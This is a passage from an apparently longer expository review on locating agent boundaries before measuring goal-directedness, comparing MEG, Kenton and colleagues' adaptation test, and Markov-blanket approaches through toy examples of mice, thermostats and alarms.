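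Trying every division takes a lot of computation. *Automated extraction of mutual independence patterns using Bayesian comparison of partition models* (2020) points out that three variables already have five partitions, counting the undivided set, and uses sampling to explore larger cases. Ten variables have 115,975 partitions, and twenty have about 52 trillion. Even if we only divide sets in two, searching all the candidates in a world of twenty variables means calculating scores for about 1.7 billion divisions.

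The smallest surplus also tends to come from cutting off one unimportant part, as happened with integrated information. This partly helps a boundary search. If we add a clock to a pair of smoke alarms, separating the clock brings the surplus to zero, so the clock stays out. But separating a useful part that merely adds its own score also brings the surplus to zero. The whole animal would therefore need some kind of backup for every part we included to keep its surplus above zero.

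Finally, the surplus can still grow with size. If any one of ten smoke alarms is enough to wake the family, any group of fewer than ten scores zero, because the remaining alarms would still wake them. All ten together score about 3 nats. However the ten are divided, the surplus is therefore about 3 nats, compared with 0.9 for two alarms, so the search selects the house with more alarms.

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* finds a similar effect in its own measure. The highest possible value is the number of parts minus one, multiplied by −ln P(whole pattern). Ten variables that all copy one fair coin reach 9 × ln 2 = 6.24 nats when split into ten parts, but only 0.69 nats when split into two. The thesis suggests dividing by this maximum, which gives 1 in both cases, but doesn't use the normalized version further. In a boundary search, normalizing would bring back the ties between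 small, perfectly reliable sets.

Combining the two repairs creates a new problem. Treating the ten mice in their mazes as one agent saved 1,740 bits, while treating them as separate agents saved 120 bits each, or 1,200 in total. Subtracting the separate savings leaves a surplus of 540 bits, although the mice have nothing to do with one another. The whole surplus comes from describing the planner once instead of ten times. If the bits needed to describe the planner aren't counted, as in Orseau and colleagues' experiments, each mouse saves 180 bits and the group saves 1,800, so there is no surplus. Whether ten independent mice count as one agent would therefore depend on whether we include the planner's description in the total.

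## Can the boundary be fixed by another test before goals are measured?

Other tests can only partly fix the boundary before goals are measured. We can test whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. This excludes the always-open door and the rock in the pipe, and it separates ten unconnected mice from one another. But it requires experiments on the system, and someone still has to choose and label the variables. We can instead look for a statistical separation between inside and outside, but the whole world, a stone and a clock in an empty room all pass that test. Results without a named source are calculated from the definitions.

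### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

MEG depends only on what a system actually does, whereas Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm, unlike the rock in the pipe, meets this condition, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues prefer this test to the approach in *Agents and Devices*, which can't shorten the description of a policy that is already very short, such as that of a mouse with only two options, even though the mouse might adapt.

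To make the idea precise, they give every ordinary variable a companion, its *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. These two probabilities and the mouse's decision rule are all values of mechanism variables.

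If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up where it intended only 25% of the time. Choosing right then gets it the cheese only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese should choose left instead.

The mouse needs a chance to find out about the change, so we imagine putting it on the ice repeatedly. We intervene on an ordinary variable in a single round, after the mouse has finished learning, perhaps by carrying it to the other end. We intervene on a mechanism variable by changing the ice in every round and waiting for the mouse's habits to settle.

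### From experiments to agents

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Look at the arrows between mechanism variables. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule means that the mouse's habits depend on where the cheese usually is.
3. Check whether each of these arrows is *terminal*. The arrow from the cheese must remain when getting the cheese has no further effects, which suggests that the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake. It must also disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, which suggests that the mouse was adapting because of the consequences.
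4. Wherever there is a terminal arrow, label the variable that adapts a decision and the variable it adapts to a utility. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The mouse also adapts to how slippery the ice is, but that arrow isn't terminal, because the mouse would stop adapting if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. Two are particularly demanding: agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time isn't optimal, so the full guarantee doesn't cover it. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the mouse's decision as long as its habits respond to the experiments, but it may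 also wrongly label other variables as decisions.

The experiments could take a very long time. Twenty ordinary variables and their mechanisms make 40 variables, or 1,560 ordered pairs. Even if each variable had only two settings, testing one pair could require trying 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, combinations of the other 38. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist but usually need extra assumptions. They demonstrate their procedure on worked examples, not on a real system.

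### The door, the ten mice and the baby

Suppose that our mice can learn and that the door has rusted open. The adaptation test then gives better answers than a search for the highest MEG:

| System | Highest MEG | Adaptation test |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and one always-open door | Mouse and door together, 0.74 | The mouse |
| Ten mice in separate corridors | All ten together, 1.93 | Ten agents |
| Rock blocking a pipe | The rock, 2.30 | No agent |
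| Row of eight variables, always 0 | Every second variable, 2.77 | No agent |

Each mouse adapts only to what happens to its own cheese, so no terminal arrows link one mouse to another, and the ten mice count as ten agents. If we then measure MEG, each mouse scores 0.19. The mouse no longer has to outscore the door, because the first test excludes the door before we measure MEG.

The test also helps with a problem that arose when we let the search choose the target. A thermostat installed for a baby's sake and one installed to protect a piano both seemed to have the temperature as their goal. Suppose the baby learns to sleep equally well at any temperature. The baby's parents would then stop adjusting their thermostat when the heating changed, so the temperature was only a means to the baby's sleep. The piano's owner would keep adjusting theirs. The test works only if the model includes the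 baby's sleep. Otherwise, the procedure labels the temperature as the utility.

### A thermostat and its designer

These thermostats have owners who adjust them. If a thermostat instead follows a fixed rule, it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. They imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

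They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, while the finished policy generally isn't one, because it no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

This explains why a rock that a plumber chose for its size seems different from one that rolled into the pipe. But it is an awkward way to find a physical boundary. If we ask which object in the room regulates the temperature, the answer "the thermostat and its design process" includes people who have never been in the room. A mouse that ran towards cheese purely by instinct and never learned would also fail the test by itself, so we would have to include the evolution of mice inside the boundary.

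The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision aimed at correct readings. Without the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision. Without the readings, the blueprint is a decision aimed at producing that kind of thermometer. They consider all three descriptions reasonable and accept that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables.

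The number of agents also depends on how detailed the model is. For example, a learning program can have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. A detailed model of this program therefore contains two agents, while a coarser model contains one.

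### Who decides what counts as a mechanism?

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both this procedure and MEG, and in an appendix to the MEG paper they and their colleagues object that the procedure's result depends on an arbitrary label. In their example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on before it moves. We can label the cheese's side an ordinary variable or a mechanism, since it determines whether going left leads to cheese. The causal structure is essentially the same either way, but the procedure finds an agent only when we use the mechanism label. MEG gives the same score with either label.

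Labelling a variable as a mechanism can even make a fixed-rule thermostat count as an agent. The room's starting temperature determines whether turning the heater on brings the room to 20 degrees, so we could call it a mechanism. The thermostat responds to it, so the procedure would count the thermostat as an agent if we could only change the starting temperature between 19 and 21. If we could also disconnect the heater, the thermostat would keep switching even though this no longer had any effect, and so would fail the test for a terminal arrow. A wider range of experiments therefore answers part of the objection, but the modeller has to include them.

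MacDermott and colleagues also say that the earlier procedure assumes some variables in the model are utilities, while MEG adds a utility function as a hypothesis. They contrast the procedure's yes-or-no answer with MEG's degree of goal-directedness, and describe the procedure as theoretical and MEG as straightforward to implement.

But "Measuring Goal-Directedness" acknowledges that MEG has a drawback. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar situations may fail in new ones, and changing what a policy does only in its starting situation can greatly change its score, because the policy then ends up in different situations. The paper suggests that measuring MEG under interventions might help, and leaves this to future work. This would bring the two approaches closer together, because an intervention could make an open door keep the mouse from its cheese, and the rusted door would still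 stay open.

### Boundaries that screen off the inside

We can also draw the boundary using a Markov blanket. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives us no more information about the inside. For example, suppose the mouse's nose detects the cheese, its brain responds to its nose, and its legs respond to its brain. The nose and legs are a Markov blanket around the brain because, once we know what the nose detected and what the legs did, learning the cheese's position gives us no more information about the brain.

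We couldn't have done this with the original three-variable network. There, the mouse is a single variable and its blanket consists of the other two, the cheese's position and the outcome, so no variable is left to represent the outside.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch adds time and direction. He divides the state of the world into four parts. The *viscera* V are the inside of a living system. The *active boundary* A, such as the legs, carries influence outwards, and the *passive boundary* P, such as the nose, carries it inwards. The environment E is everything else. Two quantities measure how much information gets past the boundary:

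Infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

A prime marks the state at the next moment. I(X; Y | Z) is the information that X and Y share when Z is known. Infiltration is therefore the information the environment gives about the system's next state when we know the system's current state. If it is zero, everything that enters comes through the passive boundary. Exfiltration is the information the viscera give about the surroundings' next state when we know everything else.

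Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that preserve itself. A decision rule predicts the next state of the viscera and the active boundary from the current state of the system. The rule has to keep predicting well, so the system's choices mustn't destroy the boundary that makes the prediction possible. The system doesn't have to maximize anything, and Critch thinks many organisms are better described as settling for good enough outcomes. He avoids the word "agent" because living systems are often not very agentic.

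### Almost anything can have a blanket

These criteria also have trivial solutions. If the whole world is the inside, there is no outside to exchange information with, so both infiltration and exfiltration are zero. They are also zero for a clock in an empty room if the clock doesn't interact with anything outside itself. With ten such clocks in separate rooms, all 1,023 non-empty sets of clocks have perfect boundaries.

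An ordinary blanket doesn't exclude the scattered set in the row of eight variables either. When every variable is always 0, none carries information about the others, so all 255 non-empty sets pass, even without a boundary. If the first variable is random and each later one copies the one before it, all eight carry the same bit, and knowing any one of them is enough to know the rest. We can then choose any variable as the boundary and divide the other seven between inside and outside however we like. There are 1,008 ways to do this with at least one variable on each side. We could find out which variables affect which by experiment, but not from the statistics alone.

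A stone also has a Markov blanket, because the outside world affects its core only through its surface. It even seems to meet Critch's condition about decisions, since the rule "stay the same" predicts the stone's behavior well and keeps it intact.

The rock in the pipe would pass the blanket test and still score 2.30 in the second stage, because MEG compares behaviour with uniform chance. The rusted door would pass both stages for the same reason. If we use blankets only to find candidates, the second stage has to reject objects like these, so it also needs a mechanical baseline.

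### How much may leak?

Real boundaries leak, so a practical test has to allow some leakage, and someone has to decide how much. Suppose two mice live in the same room. Beyond what its nose and legs account for, each mouse's brain shares 0.01 nats of information with the rest of the room, and the two brains share another 0.10 nats with each other. If these leaks are independent, a boundary around one mouse leaks 0.11 nats and a boundary around both leaks 0.02.

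If we allow less than 0.02 nats, only the whole room passes. Between 0.02 and 0.11, the pair also passes, and from 0.11 upwards each mouse passes on its own too. If we always choose the smallest set that passes, tightening the limit changes our choice from one mouse to the pair and then to the whole room, although the mice themselves haven't changed.

We also have to decide how to combine leaks over time. Critch leaves open whether to use an average, a maximum or something else. If a vet operates on a mouse once, the average leak over the mouse's lifetime may be tiny, but the maximum will be large.

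Testing every set is impractical, so we might first group variables that share a lot of information and then test only those groups. But this grouping can combine unrelated things. Two thermostats in different buildings that respond to the same weather always switch together, so they share up to 0.69 nats even if neither affects the other. A smoke alarm that never sounds while we are watching shares no information with any other variable, so the grouping would leave it out of the house's safety system.

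### Boundaries that move

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* reviews where existing formal models get their boundaries, and most of them assume the boundary. They represent the agent by one variable at each moment and the environment by another, then study how the agent learns, controls its surroundings or stays autonomous. The thesis mentions Orseau and Ring's objection that a realistic model can't assume the agent's memory is separate from the environment, because the environment might overwrite it.

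One simulation in the review does derive a boundary from a system's behaviour. In 2013, the neuroscientist Karl Friston simulated 128 moving particles that affected each other only at close range. He recorded which particles had come close to each other during the previous 256 seconds and used these contacts to find the most interconnected group. He treated the eight most strongly connected particles as the inside, the particles they influenced as the active boundary, and the particles that influenced those eight as the sensory boundary.

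The number eight was arbitrary, and the method always found exactly one inside, so it couldn't find several agents in one system. The thesis notes that we could still say there was no agent if the eight particles didn't interact with any others. The inside could also jump to a different group of particles if their connections became stronger, and the method doesn't explain why the new group would be the same individual. Friston argued that such a system would appear to infer what happened outside and act to preserve itself. The thesis considers this an open question.

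The thesis also makes a criticism that applies to every search we have considered that selects a fixed set of variables. In the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off, a pattern called a glider moves across the grid. It occupies different cells at different times and doesn't appear at all from some starting positions, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. A mouse would raise the same difficulty if we described a room cell by cell. We can avoid it by using variables such as "the mouse's position", but we must already have identified the mouse to define them.

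For this reason, the thesis proposes identifying patterns across space and time before measuring goals. We have to know which actions and perceptions belong to the same individual before we can tell what that individual is pursuing. This is a good argument for two stages, although the thesis leaves the definition of goal-directedness to later work. It also gives soap bubbles as an example of individuals that are not agents.

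### What we gain and lose by measuring goals second

The main benefit of fixing the boundary first is that a larger set can't score highest just by adding up the scores of its parts, provided the first test returns parts that don't overlap. The adaptation test meets this condition by assigning each decision to one agent. Blankets can overlap, because a cell in the mouse's brain, the whole brain and the whole mouse can all have one. If we measure goals for all of these, MEG can again favour the larger sets. Keeping only the smallest set with a blanket may leave us with a single cell, while keeping only the largest gives us the whole world.

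Testing for blankets also can't distinguish a team held together only by a shared goal from a pair of strangers. Suppose two people agree on a plan, travel to different cities and carry it out without further contact. Each person has a blanket, and so does the pair, but the same is true of any two strangers. A test based on blankets alone must therefore either exclude the team or include every pair of strangers as well.

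The adaptation test fails in a different way, by counting separate agents as one. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a robot that helps a human while learning what she wants. Because the human and the robot have the same utility, the test treats them as a single agent. It would also merge two strangers who both adapt their behaviour to the same outcome, such as the level of a river they both want to keep from flooding. Kenton and colleagues hope to separate such agents in future by considering what each one remembers.

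Their procedure can also miss an agent that reaches its goal only by changing how someone else behaves. Suppose a customer tips well so that the waiter will make a habit of serving her first. Her tip today doesn't affect today's service, but her tipping policy affects the waiter's policy. The procedure requires a path from a decision to its utility through the ordinary variables, so it would treat her tip as a chance event. She would never reach the second stage, even if the goal of getting good service predicted her tips very well.
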